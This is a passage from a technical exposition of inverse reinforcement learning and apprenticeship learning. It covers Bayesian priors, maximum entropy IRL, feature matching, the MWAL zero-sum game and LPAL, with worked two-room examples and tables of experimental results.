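The recordings give information only about the gap r(B) − r(A). The probability of choosing B from the corridor is 1/(1 + exp(−9α(r(B) − r(A)))), which doesn't depend on the corridor's reward. Two rewards with the same gap therefore keep exactly the ratio of probabilities that the prior gave them, however many recordings there are. If the prior puts the average reward of every place at 0, the posterior average for A falls below that of the corridor, and an agent that finds B blocked stays in the corridor. A designer who believes that standing in corridors is unpleasant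 can choose a prior under which the same agent enters A. The designer's choice of α also affects the inferred size of the gap, because the probabilities depend only on the product of the two. Halving α and doubling all the rewards leaves every probability unchanged.

Ramachandran and Amir suggest matching the prior to the problem. A uniform prior suits problems where only the range of the rewards is known. A Laplace prior, which falls off exponentially on both sides of zero, suits problems where most states have rewards close to zero. For an adventure game, they built a prior in which similar states tend to have similar rewards. For example, once the agent has the treasure from behind a door, it makes no difference whether the door is locked.

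A designer who picks a penalty for a margin method also implicitly picks a prior over rewards. Ng and Russell penalise the sum of absolute rewards, and the logarithm of a Laplace prior is a constant minus a multiple of that sum. Ramachandran and Amir proved that, for an optimal expert whose whole policy is known, Ng and Russell's programme returns the most probable reward under such a prior. Choi and Kim showed that maximum margin planning, without its loss term, finds the most probable reward under a Gaussian prior, whose logarithm contains the sum of squares.

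A learner still has to act, and the two papers differ on which reward it should use. Ramachandran and Amir recommend the average reward under the posterior. Because returns are linear in the reward, a policy's return averaged over the posterior equals its return under the average reward. The best policy for the average reward therefore loses the least return on average. They add that the posterior often has several peaks, and that the highest one may represent it badly.

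Choi and Kim reply with an example that has five states in a row. One action moves right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and the other returns to the left end. The true rewards are 0.1 at the left end, 1 at the right end and 0 between, so the first action is optimal everywhere, and the expert takes it in every state in the data. The learner estimates only the rewards at the two ends. Even with a prior centred on the true values, the optimal policy for the average reward takes the wrong action at the left end. With a uniform prior, it also takes the wrong action in the next state. The most probable reward gives the right policy under both priors.

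An average of feasible rewards is always feasible, but this average also includes infeasible ones. A fallible expert could have produced the same data under an infeasible reward, so infeasible rewards keep some probability and pull the average out of the cone. Ramachandran and Amir's theorem still holds, since it guarantees the smallest average loss over everything the learner considers possible. A learner who thinks the expert may have made a mistake can rationally depart from what the expert did, although in this example the expert had made none.

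Ramachandran and Amir tested the average on random MDPs with 10 to 1,000 states, using experts that were good but not optimal. It came closer to the true reward than Ng and Russell's method did, and its policy lost less return. Their algorithm is slow because it approximates the average by a random walk through the space of rewards and solves a planning problem whenever the optimal policy changes. In 2022, Gleave and Toyer wrote in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that researchers had still demonstrated the Bayesian approach only in relatively simple environments.

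### As random as the evidence allows

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) treats the expert's irregular behaviour as evidence about the reward. In an extended abstract of the same name, Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey objected that maximum margin planning works badly when no single policy is much better than all the others, often because of noise. They applied their own method to more than 100,000 miles of GPS recordings from Pittsburgh taxi drivers, learned how the drivers weigh features such as the type of road and the number of lanes, and used the result to recommend routes.

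The method follows from one instruction: match the expert's feature expectations, and otherwise be as random as possible. Let the reward be f(s, a) = θ·φ(s, a), a weighted sum of features φ with weights θ, and let μ(π) be the feature expectations of policy π, the expected discounted total of each feature. The return is then θ·μ(π), so a policy with the same feature expectations as the expert earns the same return whatever the weights are. Usually many policies match. Gleave and Toyer's derivation picks the one with the highest causal entropy,

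H(π) = E[ −log π(a₀|s₀) − γ log π(a₁|s₁) − … ]

which is zero for a policy that never randomises. To handle the constraint μ(π) = μ(π_E), we attach a multiplier to each feature and form

H(π) + θ·(μ(π) − μ(π_E))

We then maximise this over policies, and choose the θ that makes the maximum as small as possible. The multipliers act as reward weights, because θ·μ(π) is the return under the reward θ·φ. For a fixed θ, the best policy maximises return plus entropy.

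Consider a single state, and let Q(a) be the return and future entropy that follow from action a. The policy has to maximise

Σ π(a)·[Q(a) − log π(a)]

with probabilities that add up to 1. Setting the derivatives to zero shows that Q(a) − log π(a) must be the same number for every action. Call it V. Then π(a) = exp(Q(a) − V), and since the probabilities add up to 1, V = log Σ exp Q(a). Applying this in every state gives

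Q(s, a) = θ·φ(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′|s, a) V(s′)

V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s, a)

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

The first two lines are the Bellman equation with a smooth function in place of the maximum. The third is the softmax policy, in which an action's probability grows exponentially with its value.

The algorithm finds θ by gradient descent on the maximum, whose derivative with respect to θ is μ(π) − μ(π_E). It therefore raises the weight of any feature that the expert collects more of than the current policy does, lowers the weight of any feature that the expert collects less of, and stops when μ(π) = μ(π_E). This is already a game between a policy that maximises an objective and weights that minimise it, where the objective includes a bonus for randomness. Gleave and Toyer also show that the same updates maximise the probability of the recorded actions. This justification doesn't need a linear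 reward, so a neural network can replace the weighted sum.

In the two rooms, let the features record which place the agent is in, so that the weights are the three rewards. With no choice inside a room, the rooms are still worth 10·r(A) and 10·r(B), and the policy goes to B with probability

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−9(r(B) − r(A))))

The zero reward predicts that an expert goes to A and B equally often, so it can't explain one who goes to B 90 percent of the time. Matching that frequency requires 9(r(B) − r(A)) = ln(0.9/0.1) = ln 9, so r(B) − r(A) = ln 9 / 9 ≈ 0.244. For an expert who goes to B 60 percent of the time, the gap is 0.045, whereas maximum margin planning selected the same reward for both experts.

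The level of the rewards is still undetermined. The rewards (0, 0, 0.244), (5, −1, −0.756) and (−3, 2, 2.244) all predict 90 percent exactly. The second makes the corridor better than A and the third makes it worse, so they lead to different choices when B is blocked. In general, the ambiguity from potential shaping remains, as Kang's result on entropy-regularised experts implies.

If the expert goes to B in every recording, the updates increase the gap forever, because no finite gap gives a 100 percent preference. A 99 percent preference needs a gap of 0.51, and a 99.9 percent preference needs 0.77. An expert who goes to B only 90 percent of the time can still do so in all of ten recordings by chance, with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. A prior that makes very large rewards improbable keeps the gap finite, but it then determines how large the gap is.

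The method also depends on how the designer lists the actions. Suppose room A has two buttons that both do nothing, so the agent has two ways of staying there. Choosing between them at random adds ln 2 of entropy at every step, which is worth 9·ln 2 from the corridor. With a reward of zero, the softmax policy now goes to A 512 times out of 513. Explaining an expert who goes to B 90 percent of the time now requires r(B) − r(A) to be 0.937 instead of 0.244. This increase of 0.693 is larger than the 0.244 that was inferred from the expert's behaviour.

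The word "causal" refers to a correction introduced in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010). The earlier version maximised the entropy of whole trajectories, including randomness from the environment as well as the policy. Suppose an agent with zero reward can either enter a known room or flip a coin to pick between two others. Ignoring discounting, the trajectories are most random when each room has a probability of ⅓, so under the earlier criterion the agent flips the coin two times out of three. Gleave and Toyer warn that this is a bias towards actions with uncertain and possibly risky outcomes. Causal entropy counts only the randomness in the agent's own choices, given what it knows when it acts, so the agent flips the coin half the time. The two versions agree when every action has a certain outcome.

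### Closeness to the true reward

Choi and Kim compared these methods on grids where they had chosen the rewards. In one test they divided a grid of 24 by 24 cells into 36 regions, drew a reward weight for each region from a Gaussian distribution, and gave every algorithm ten recordings of 50 steps. They measured the distance between the learned and true weights, and how much return the learned policy lost under the true weights. They gave some of the Bayesian methods the same Gaussian as a prior, and the penalty in maximum margin planning also amounts to a Gaussian prior.

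| Method | Prior | Distance from true weights | Return lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin planning | Gaussian | 0.85 | 10.74 |
| Maximum entropy | uniform | 6.05 | 0.33 |
| Maximum entropy | Gaussian | 0.83 | 0.19 |
| Bayesian, average reward | uniform | 3.27 | 1.38 |
| Bayesian, average reward | Gaussian | 0.86 | 2.21 |
| Bayesian, most probable reward | uniform | 4.45 | 0.13 |
| Bayesian, most probable reward | Gaussian | 0.83 | 0.16 |

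Every method with a Gaussian prior came within 0.9 of the true weights, and every method with a uniform prior was more than 3 away. Some of that distance is only a difference in scale, but the pattern suggests that methods got close to the true reward mostly because of information the researchers had put into the prior. Closeness to the true weights was also a poor predictor of how well the policy performed. Maximum margin planning had nearly the closest weights and by far the worst policy, which Choi and Kim attribute to the small number of recordings. The policy that lost the least return came from weights about five times as far from the true weights.

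## Matching the expert under every candidate reward

A learner that only has to act well can look for a policy that does as well as the expert under every reward that might be the true one, instead of settling on one reward. Abbeel and Ng made this search manageable by assuming that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, w·φ(s). Each feature lies between 0 and 1, and the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1. The designer has to list the features but doesn't have to know their weights.

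As in the maximum entropy method, a policy's return is then w·μ(π). Suppose its feature expectations, μ(π), lie within a distance ε of the expert's, μ_E. Then for any permitted weights,

|w·μ(π) − w·μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖₂ · ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖₂ ≤ ε

The first step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The second holds because ‖w‖₂, the Euclidean length of the weights, is never more than the sum of their absolute values. The policy's return is therefore within ε of the expert's, whatever the weights are. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) presents this as a practical reformulation of inverse reinforcement learning, in which the goal is to match the expert's features rather than recover the reward.

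With one feature for every state-action pair, a weighted sum of features can express any reward. But the feature expectations are then the occupancy measure, so the learner has to match how often the expert visits every pair. A shorter list of features lets the learner differ from the expert in ways that don't affect those features. If the list omits something the true reward depends on, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the largest resulting error in any state's reward.

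### Guessing rewards until none favours the expert

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm alternates between rewards and policies:

1. Start a list with any policy, and compute its feature expectations.
2. Guess a reward. Choose the weights, with ‖w‖₂ at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy on the list by the largest margin t.
3. Stop if t is at most ε.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find an optimal policy for the guessed reward, add it to the list and go back to step 2.

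Step 2 resembles Ng and Russell's search for the largest margin, except that it compares the expert only with the policies found so far. When the loop stops, for every permitted reward there is at least one policy on the list that scores no more than ε below the expert.

Which policy on the list does at least as well as the expert may depend on the reward. For example, an expert might go to room B 60 percent of the time and to room A the rest. With one feature for being in each room, the expert's feature expectations are (3.6, 5.4), while always going to A gives (9, 0) and always going to B gives (0, 9). If the list starts with the policy of going to A, the first guess is a reward of about −0.71 in A and 0.71 in B, and the optimal policy for it goes to B. The loop stops once both policies are on the list. If A has the higher weight, going to A beats the expert, and otherwise going to B does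 at least as well. A learner that doesn't know which weight is higher can't be sure that either policy alone will do as well as the expert.

Mixing the policies solves this. At the start, the learner picks A with probability 0.4 or B with probability 0.6, then follows that policy throughout. Its feature expectations are 0.4 × (9, 0) + 0.6 × (0, 9) = (3.6, 5.4), so it earns exactly the expert's return under all weights. Abbeel and Ng find the best mixture by solving a small optimisation problem. Alternatively, the designer can inspect the policies and pick one. With k features, the designer never needs to inspect more than k + 1 policies.

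The guessed reward doesn't have to be the true one, because the guarantee depends only on the feature expectations. In this example the guess isn't feasible, since an expert who sometimes goes to A can be optimal only if the rooms are equally good. The guess was still useful because it led to the policy needed for the mixture.

A simpler version, the projection method, keeps a single point, the feature expectations of the current mixture. The guessed weights point from there towards μ_E. The optimal policy for those weights gives a new point, and the method moves to the place nearest μ_E on the line between the old point and the new one. Each move shrinks the remaining distance by at least a fixed factor for as long as that distance exceeds ε. Abbeel and Ng proved that both versions stop after a number of iterations on the order of

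k / ((1 − γ)²ε²) · log(k / ((1 − γ)ε))

They also proved that 2k/(ε(1 − γ))² · log(2k/δ) recordings of the expert are enough for the guarantee to hold with probability 1 − δ, but this bound is very cautious. Their 128 by 128 grid had 64 features and γ = 0.99, so the bound requires about 100,000 recordings to come within a tenth of the largest possible return with 95 percent confidence. In the experiment, a few recordings were enough to approach the expert's performance.

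They also tried the method on a driving simulator, where one of them demonstrated five styles for two minutes each. One style avoided collisions, and another hit as many cars as possible. The algorithm reproduced each style recognisably, though not exactly. When trying to hit cars, the demonstrator spent 47 percent of the time in the middle lane, while the learned policy spent 32 percent there. The guessed weight for collisions was negative for the style that avoided them and positive for the style that sought them, as expected, although the theory doesn't guarantee this.

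### The zero-sum game

Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, objected that a learner that matches a bad expert will itself be bad. Abbeel and Ng's two-sided bound keeps the learner from doing much worse than the expert but also from doing much better, so Syed and Schapire wanted only the lower bound.

They let the features range from −1 to 1 and required the weights to be non-negative and to add up to 1. The designer therefore has to know the direction of each feature, so that more of it is better, other things being equal. Collisions, for example, need a minus sign. These weights define the reward class, the set of rewards that might be the true one. The learner picks a policy ψ, a reward player picks weights w from the class, and the payoff is the learner's margin over the expert:

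w·μ(ψ) − w·μ_E

The learner tries to make this as large as possible and the reward player tries to make it as small as possible. This is the imitation game. It is zero-sum, because whatever one player gains, the other loses. The game value is the best margin that the learner can guarantee:

v\* = max_ψ min_w [ w·μ(ψ) − w·μ_E ]

A policy that achieves v\* earns at least v\* more than the expert under every reward in the class, including the true one.

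*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a game without an adversary, in which a human who knows the reward and a robot that doesn't both receive the human's reward. *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning* (Goktas, Greenwald and colleagues, 2025) and *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* (Barbara, Poiani and colleagues, 2026) infer the payoffs of players in an existing game from how they play. The imitation game, by contrast, is only a device for choosing the learner's policy.

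The learner's options in the imitation game are mixed policies. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in the same state, and a mixed policy draws one deterministic policy at the start and follows it from then on. The expert who goes to B 60 percent of the time shows why the draw is necessary. These are the payoffs when each player makes a single definite choice:

| | Learner goes to A | Learner goes to B |
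|---|---|---|
| All weight on "in A" | 5.4 | −3.6 |
| All weight on "in B" | −5.4 | 3.6 |

If the learner commits to one door and the reward player then picks the worst weights, the learner gets −3.6 at best. If the reward player commits first, the learner can always get at least 0. So without mixing, the order of moves matters. But if the learner goes to B with probability 0.6, its payoff is 0 in both rows, and moving first is no longer a disadvantage.

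John von Neumann's minimax theorem says that this always happens when both players can randomise over finitely many options:

max_ψ min_w [ w·μ(ψ) − w·μ_E ] = min_w max_ψ [ w·μ(ψ) − w·μ_E ]

The player who moves second may know the other's probabilities, but not which move was drawn. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who announces that she will choose each move with probability ⅓ gives her opponent no advantage.

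Syed and Schapire use the theorem to prove that v\* is never negative. On the right-hand side, the reward player commits to weights before the learner chooses. For any fixed reward, some deterministic policy is optimal, so the learner can choose it and earn at least as much as the expert. The learner's best margin is therefore at least 0 for any weights, and v\* is the smallest of these margins. This argument doesn't require the expert to be deterministic or optimal. v\* can be positive if some policy beats the expert on every feature.

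*Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming* (Syed, Bowling and Schapire, 2008) gives a shorter argument for policies that may randomise in each state. The learner can then choose the expert's policy, which has a margin of 0 under every reward, so the learner's best policy can't have a negative margin under any reward.

### Multiplicative weights

One could write out the whole payoff table and solve the game by standard methods, but the table has a column for every deterministic policy. A grid of 256 cells with five actions has 5²⁵⁶ of them, or about 10¹⁷⁹. Syed and Schapire therefore adapted an algorithm that Yoav Freund and Schapire had designed for very large games. It stores only one number per feature. They call their version MWAL, for "multiplicative weights for apprenticeship learning", and it works as follows:

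1. Take the environment without its reward, and an estimate of μ_E from recordings of the expert.
2. Choose a number of rounds T and set β = 1 / (1 + √(2 ln k / T)), which is slightly less than 1 when T is large.
3. Define a score for each feature i, ((1 − γ)(μ(i) − μ_E(i)) + 2) / 4. This converts the learner's margin on the feature to a scale from 0 to 1.
4. Give every feature a weight of 1.
5. Repeat steps 6 to 9 for T rounds.
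6. Divide the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1.
7. Find an optimal policy for the reward w·φ.
8. Compute the policy's feature expectations.
9. Multiply each feature's weight by β raised to the power of its score.
10. After the last round, stop.
11. Return the mixed policy that chooses each of the T policies with probability 1/T.

In step 7, the learner makes a best response, meaning it fully optimises against the reward player's current choice. In step 9, the reward player makes only a small adjustment. Because β is below 1, a high score shrinks a weight more than a low score does. Weight therefore moves towards the features on which the learner does badly compared with the expert, and those features count for more when the learner chooses its next policy.

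Step 9 is a no-regret update. Over many rounds, the reward player's average payoff comes close to what it would have been with the best fixed weights, chosen with hindsight. Let Δ be the remaining gap. Syed (2010), in *Reinforcement Learning Without Rewards*, his doctoral thesis, builds the guarantee from this property, and the main argument is short:

v\* ≤ average margin of the T policies, each under the weights of its own round ≤ worst margin of the final mixture + Δ

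The left inequality holds because the learner moves second, so by the minimax theorem it gets at least v\* in every round. The right inequality is the no-regret property. The mixture's margin under any fixed weights is the average of its policies' margins, so the best fixed weights for the reward player are the worst ones for the mixture. The mixture's margin is therefore at least v\* − Δ under any fixed weights.

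The same argument also proves the minimax theorem itself. With the right-hand side of the theorem in place of v\*, it shows that the learner loses at most Δ by moving first, and Δ can be made arbitrarily small. Moving first can't be an advantage either, so the two sides of the theorem are equal.

The gap Δ depends on how far the initial weights can be from the best fixed weights. Syed measures this distance by relative entropy, which is at most ln k when all features start with equal weight. Whenever the reward player does noticeably worse in a round than the best fixed weights would have, the update moves its weights closer to them. The relative entropy can't fall below zero, so the total regret is limited. After T rounds, Δ is on the order of √(ln k / T) / (1 − γ) in units of return.

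### The rounds in two rooms

The expert from earlier, who always goes to B, has feature expectations (0, 9). The weights start at ½ for being in A and ½ for being in B. Both doors then give a return of 4.5, so the learner may choose either.

If it goes to B, it matches the expert on both features. Both scores are ½, both weights shrink by the same factor and the next round looks the same. If it goes to A, its margins are +9 on "in A" and −9 on "in B", and the scores are

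(0.1 × 9 + 2) / 4 = 0.725 and (0.1 × (−9) + 2) / 4 = 0.275

With T = 100, β is about 0.895. After step 9 and the next normalisation, the weights are about 0.487 for A and 0.513 for B. Going to B is now worth 4.61 and going to A is worth 4.39, so the learner goes to B. This matches the expert and leaves the proportions of the weights unchanged, so the learner goes to B in every later round.

The learner therefore goes to A in at most one round, and the final mixture chooses A with probability at most 1/T. In the worst case, all the true reward is in B, and the mixture falls short of the expert by 9/T, or 0.09 after 100 rounds. Syed and Schapire's general theorem, which also allows for errors in estimating μ_E, requires about 350,000 rounds to guarantee a shortfall of at most 0.09 with two features.

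We can learn very little about the expert's reward from the final weights. They favour B by 0.513 to 0.487 whether the expert cares a lot about B or hardly at all. With more rounds, β is closer to 1 and the weights move less. After a million rounds they are about 0.5001 and 0.4999, while the learner's policy is almost exactly the expert's.

### Fewer rounds and a one-sided guarantee

For k features, Syed and Schapire's algorithm needs a number of rounds proportional to ln k, compared with k ln k for Abbeel and Ng's. Going from 1,000 features to 2,000 raises ln k by 10 percent and k ln k by 120 percent. Each round takes about the same amount of computation, because both algorithms must find an optimal policy and compute its feature expectations. Syed and Schapire's bound on the number of recordings is also lower, but they didn't count this as an improvement because they believed the same analysis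 would apply to the projection method.

Later work narrowed the difference in the number of rounds needed. Syed's thesis gives a feature-matching algorithm that needs only on the order of k rounds. In each round, it points the weights from the average of the policies so far towards μ_E. *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* (Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues, 2019) showed that the projection method is equivalent to the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, a standard tool of convex optimisation. A known variant of that algorithm converges at a linear rate, meaning the error shrinks by a constant factor per iteration. Abbeel and Ng's loop is still used as a starting point. For example, *Quantum Algorithm for Apprenticeship Learning* (2025) develops classical and quantum versions of it.

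The guarantees differ as well. Abbeel and Ng's mixture has a return within ε of the expert's in either direction. Syed and Schapire's mixture satisfies

J(ψ, r) ≥ J(π_E, r) + v\* − ε

where r is the true reward, so the expert's return is not a ceiling. The error ε has to cover inexact planning, inexact feature expectations, recordings that stop early and any part of the true reward that the features can't express. It grows in proportion to each of these.

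Feature matching is also a game, but with a different reward class. If the reward player may choose any weights with ‖w‖₂ at most 1, its best choice points from the learner's feature expectations towards the expert's, and the learner's loss is the Euclidean distance between them. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (2021) describes the projection method and Syed and Schapire's algorithm as solving games that differ in how they measure distance from the expert. *Online Apprenticeship Learning* (2021) adds that the learner makes the best responses in Syed and Schapire's algorithm, while the reward player makes them in the projection method.

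All of these algorithms assume that the learner knows how the environment works. Syed and Schapire sketch a method without this assumption, in which the learner estimates the transition probabilities from recordings of the expert. It uses the estimates only for state-action pairs that the expert visited often, and assumes that every other pair leads to a "dead state". The number of recordings required grows at least as fast as the cube of the number of states, so the method is practical only for small problems.

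### Fast, bad and absent experts

Syed and Schapire compared their algorithm with the projection method in a simulator where a car drives through random traffic on a three-lane highway. Of their three features, collision is 0 during contact with another car and ½ otherwise, off-road is 0 on the grass and ½ otherwise, and speed is ½, ¾ or 1 for the three possible speeds. The "fast" expert drives at top speed and doesn't care about collisions. The "bad" expert drives slowly and tries to hit cars and leave the road. In a third test there was no expert, and the algorithm looked for the policy with the best return under the worst weights, which only requires setting μ_E to zero.

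| Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Times off-road per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast expert | fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Projection method, fast expert | fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| MWAL, fast expert | fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad expert | slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Projection method, bad expert | slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| MWAL, bad expert | medium | 0 | 0 |
| MWAL, no expert | medium | 0 | 0 |

The projection method copied both experts, as its guarantee implies. With the fast expert, MWAL more than halved the collisions but didn't slow down to avoid the rest. Syed's thesis explains that the true reward might depend only on speed, in which case any slower policy would do worse than the expert. With no expert, the learner drives as fast as it can without risking a collision, because the reward player could respond to any risk by putting all the weight on collisions.

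MWAL's results were the same with the bad expert as with no expert, so the bad expert appears to have contributed nothing. The good driving came from the features, whose directions the designer had already set so that speed was good and collisions and grass were bad. This helps if the designer chose the right directions. A designer who wanted the aggressive style from Abbeel and Ng's simulator could not have taught it to MWAL with these features.

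### Solving the game in one step

Abbeel and Ng ended their 2004 paper by suggesting that one might work directly with how often a policy visits each state-action pair, though they expected exact solutions to be feasible only for small problems. Syed, Bowling and Schapire carried this out in 2008. For a fixed policy, the worst weights put everything on the feature where the policy does worst compared with the expert, so the learner only has to maximise its smallest margin. Since feature expectations are linear in the occupancy measure d, this is a linear programme:

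maximise B

subject to B ≤ Σ d(s, a) φᵢ(s, a) − μ_E(i) for every feature i

and to the balance conditions that make d an occupancy measure

The largest value of the variable B is the value of the game, and the best d corresponds to an ordinary policy, with no random draw at the start. In the two-room example, d(A) and d(B) are the numbers of visits to rooms A and B, which add up to 9. If the expert always goes to room B, the programme maximises the variable B subject to B ≤ d(A) and B ≤ d(B) − 9. The only solution is d(A) = 0, d(B) = 9 and B = 0, so the programme recovers the expert's behaviour without any rounds of play.

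Syed and colleagues call the method LPAL, for "linear programming apprenticeship learning". They measured how long each algorithm took to reach 95 percent of an optimal expert's return on grids of various sizes. With 2,304 features on a grid of 48 by 48 cells, LPAL took 11 seconds, compared with 1,402 for the faster of two standard versions of MWAL. With only 64 features, the gain was much smaller. On the largest grid, 256 by 256 cells, LPAL took 589 seconds and the faster version of MWAL took 1,470.

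The same paper shows how to turn MWAL's mixture into an ordinary policy with the same return by averaging the occupancy measures of its policies and computing the action probabilities from the average. The paper's version of MWAL that does this was usually the slowest of all, probably because it called a linear programme solver in every round.

LPAL's main disadvantage appeared with imperfect experts. Syed and colleagues built three drivers, each of them optimal for one feature of the driving simulator and mediocre on the other two. They then drew 10,000 sets of weights at random and averaged the returns:

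| Expert | Expert's return | LPAL | MWAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives fast | 8.25 | 8.84 | 9.83 |
| Avoids collisions | 6.32 | 7.26 | 8.76 |
| Stays on the road | 7.49 | 8.12 | 9.74 |

Both algorithms beat the experts, but MWAL beat them by much more, even though the two algorithms have the same theoretical guarantees. Syed and colleagues attribute this to ties between optimal policies. The fast driver already has the highest possible total for speed, so no learner can have a positive margin on that feature, and the game value is 0. Every policy that drives at top speed and does no worse than the expert on the other two features therefore solves the linear programme, and the objective does not favour those that also avoid collisions.

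In MWAL, every feature keeps some weight in every round, so an optimal policy always improves a feature when it can do so without worsening the others. Syed speculates in his thesis that MWAL does better because multiplicative weights tend towards solutions that also do well on the second-worst feature, the third-worst and so on. He proved this tendency only under technical conditions.

LPAL also needs the full transition probabilities, whereas MWAL can use any reinforcement learning algorithm in step 7. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2020) criticises LPAL for requiring the designer to know the direction of every feature and for relying on very accurate estimates of the expert's feature expectations, which may take an extremely large number of demonstrations. Its own comparisons use a version of LPAL that allows weights of either sign. Syed and colleagues had noted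 that a designer can avoid choosing a direction by listing each feature twice, once with its sign reversed.

Every linear programme has a companion problem called its dual, and here the dual is the reward player's side of the game. *Efficient Performance Bounds for Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations* (2021) proves that if the expert is optimal for some reward in the class, the dual's solutions are exactly the feasible rewards in that class. In the two-room example, these are all the weights that put at least as much on B as on A, including equal weights, under which every policy is optimal.

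## Why uninformative rewards do no harm in the game

In the two-room game, the reward player's solution puts equal weights on A and B. These weights would not help a learner that only maximised them. The policy that solves the game still goes to B, because it has to do as well as the expert under every reward in the class.

### Scoring the expert alone or against the learner

In their lecture notes *Imitation Learning as Game-Solving*, Swamy, Wang and colleagues (2025) consider dropping the first term of the payoff J(π, f) − J(π_E, f). The reward player then only has to find a reward under which the expert scores well. With rewards between −1 and 1, the expert's return in the two rooms is r(corridor) + 9·r(B), which can't exceed 10. A constant reward of 1 reaches this maximum, but so does (1, −1, 1), which punishes A as much as possible, so the objective doesn't favour either.

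With both terms in place, a constant reward pays exactly 0, because the learner and the expert get the same return. If p is the learner's chance of going to B, the payoff is

J(π, r) − J(π_E, r) = 9(1 − p)(r(A) − r(B))

At p = 0.5, a constant reward gives a payoff of 0, while the reward with r(A) = −1 and r(B) = 1 gives −9. The reward player wants a low payoff, so it won't choose a constant reward as long as the learner sometimes goes to A. The worst reward in the class gives −18(1 − p), so the learner can rule out a negative payoff only by choosing p = 1. Every reward then gives 0, so a constant reward is as good a choice for the reward player as any other.

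The subtraction also handles most of the other ambiguity in the reward. Every degenerate reward, constant or not, gives a payoff of 0, and a shaped reward gives the same payoff as the original. But multiplying a reward by 100 multiplies the payoff by 100, so the class of rewards needs a bound such as [−1, 1]. Otherwise even the smallest departure from the expert could cause an unlimited loss.

The remaining case is the reward of places the expert avoids, such as A. The reward player gives A the lowest reward it can, and a learner that never enters A doesn't need to know how bad A is.

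### From four premises to a small imitation gap

The general argument has four premises:

1. The true reward r belongs to the reward class.
2. The learner knows the expert's return under every reward in the class to within an error ε_E.
3. The learner's policy is near equilibrium: its worst margin, computed with the estimated returns, is within ε_opt of the best possible.
4. The game value v\* is not negative. This holds whenever the learner could choose the expert's own policy.

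The errors in the estimated returns change any policy's worst margin by at most ε_E. A policy that guarantees v\* in the true game therefore guarantees at least v\* − ε_E in the estimated one, and the learner's policy comes within ε_opt of that. Going back to the true returns costs at most another ε_E. The learner's margin is then at least v\* − 2ε_E − ε_opt under every reward in the class. The true reward is one of them, so

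J(π_E, r) − J(π, r) ≤ 2ε_E + ε_opt − v\*

The argument does not assume that the learner has identified the true reward, or that the reward player's final choice resembles it. The true reward appears only in the last step, as one member of a class that the policy's guarantee already covers. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same distinction when it describes two no-regret algorithms used to obtain guarantees "for the policy, rather than the reward".

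*Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) bounds the imitation gap by 2εT for episodes of fixed length T with rewards between −1 and 1. Here ε measures how far the learner is from equilibrium per step. Behavioural cloning has no such guarantee, and its loss can grow with the square of T. The lecture notes illustrate this with an expert that stays in a good state and two learners that each leave it with probability ε per step. One learner returns immediately and the other never does. They behave identically in every state the expert visits, so no method using only the recordings can distinguish them. With 100 steps and ε = 0.001, the learner that returns loses about 0.1 and the other loses about 5. In the game, each learner's return is computed from its own trajectories, so the learner that never returns to the good state has a much worse margin.

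### Rewards that the class leaves out

Suppose the designer's only feature is "inside a room", which has the same value in A and B. Then every reward in the class is degenerate and the payoff is 0 for every p, so a learner that always goes to A has solved the game. But if the true reward is (0, 0, 1), this learner loses 9. Degenerate rewards are therefore harmless only if the class also contains rewards that separate good behaviour from bad.

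Ho and Ermon (2016), who introduced GAIL in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, objected that the earlier game-theoretic algorithms relied on weighted sums of features, which are often too restrictive unless the designer chooses the features very carefully. A learner that beats the expert on every reward in the class may still do badly if the true reward lies outside it.

If the class omits the true reward but contains one within ε_R of it in every state, Syed and Schapire's guarantee weakens by only 2ε_R/(1 − γ), because the returns of the learner and the expert can each be off by ε_R per step. At γ = 0.9 this is 20·ε_R, so an error of 0.05 per state weakens the guarantee by one unit of return, where returns range from −10 to 10.

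Recordings of the expert can't replace the designer's knowledge of what matters. Swamy and colleagues compare two drivers who imitate an expert that never leaves its lane. With the same small probability, one changes lane and stays there, and the other crashes. The recordings contain neither outcome, so we can't tell from them which mistake is worse. A reward class can distinguish the two, for instance by allowing a far larger penalty for crashing than for changing lane. Swamy and colleagues point out that such a class is often much easier to specify than the reward. The designer lists criteria such as the distance to the nearest car and the speed relative to the limit, without deciding how many minutes of travel time an extra inch of distance is worth.

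### The price of a rich class

A designer could try to avoid omissions by allowing every possible reward. The learner would then have to match the expert's occupancy measure exactly, but in practice it has only an estimate from recordings. Ho and Ermon point out that in a large environment most entries of that estimate are zero, so exact matching would forbid the learner from ever visiting those state-action pairs just because the recordings happen not to include them. The reward player could give 1 to every recorded pair and −1 to all others, forcing the learner to reproduce even the chance details of the recordings.

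In the argument above, this is a problem with ε_E, because the error bound has to hold for all rewards in the class at once. The more rewards there are, the more likely the recordings are to be misleading about at least one of them.

When rewards are weighted sums of features, Syed and Schapire's bound on the number of recordings needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. At γ = 0.9, keeping the total error below 3 units of return with 95 percent confidence takes about 960 recordings for 3 features and about 2,340 for 3,000 features, if there are no other sources of error.

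A similar result holds for more general classes. Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, prove that a number of recordings proportional to

σ_E² · log|R| / ε²

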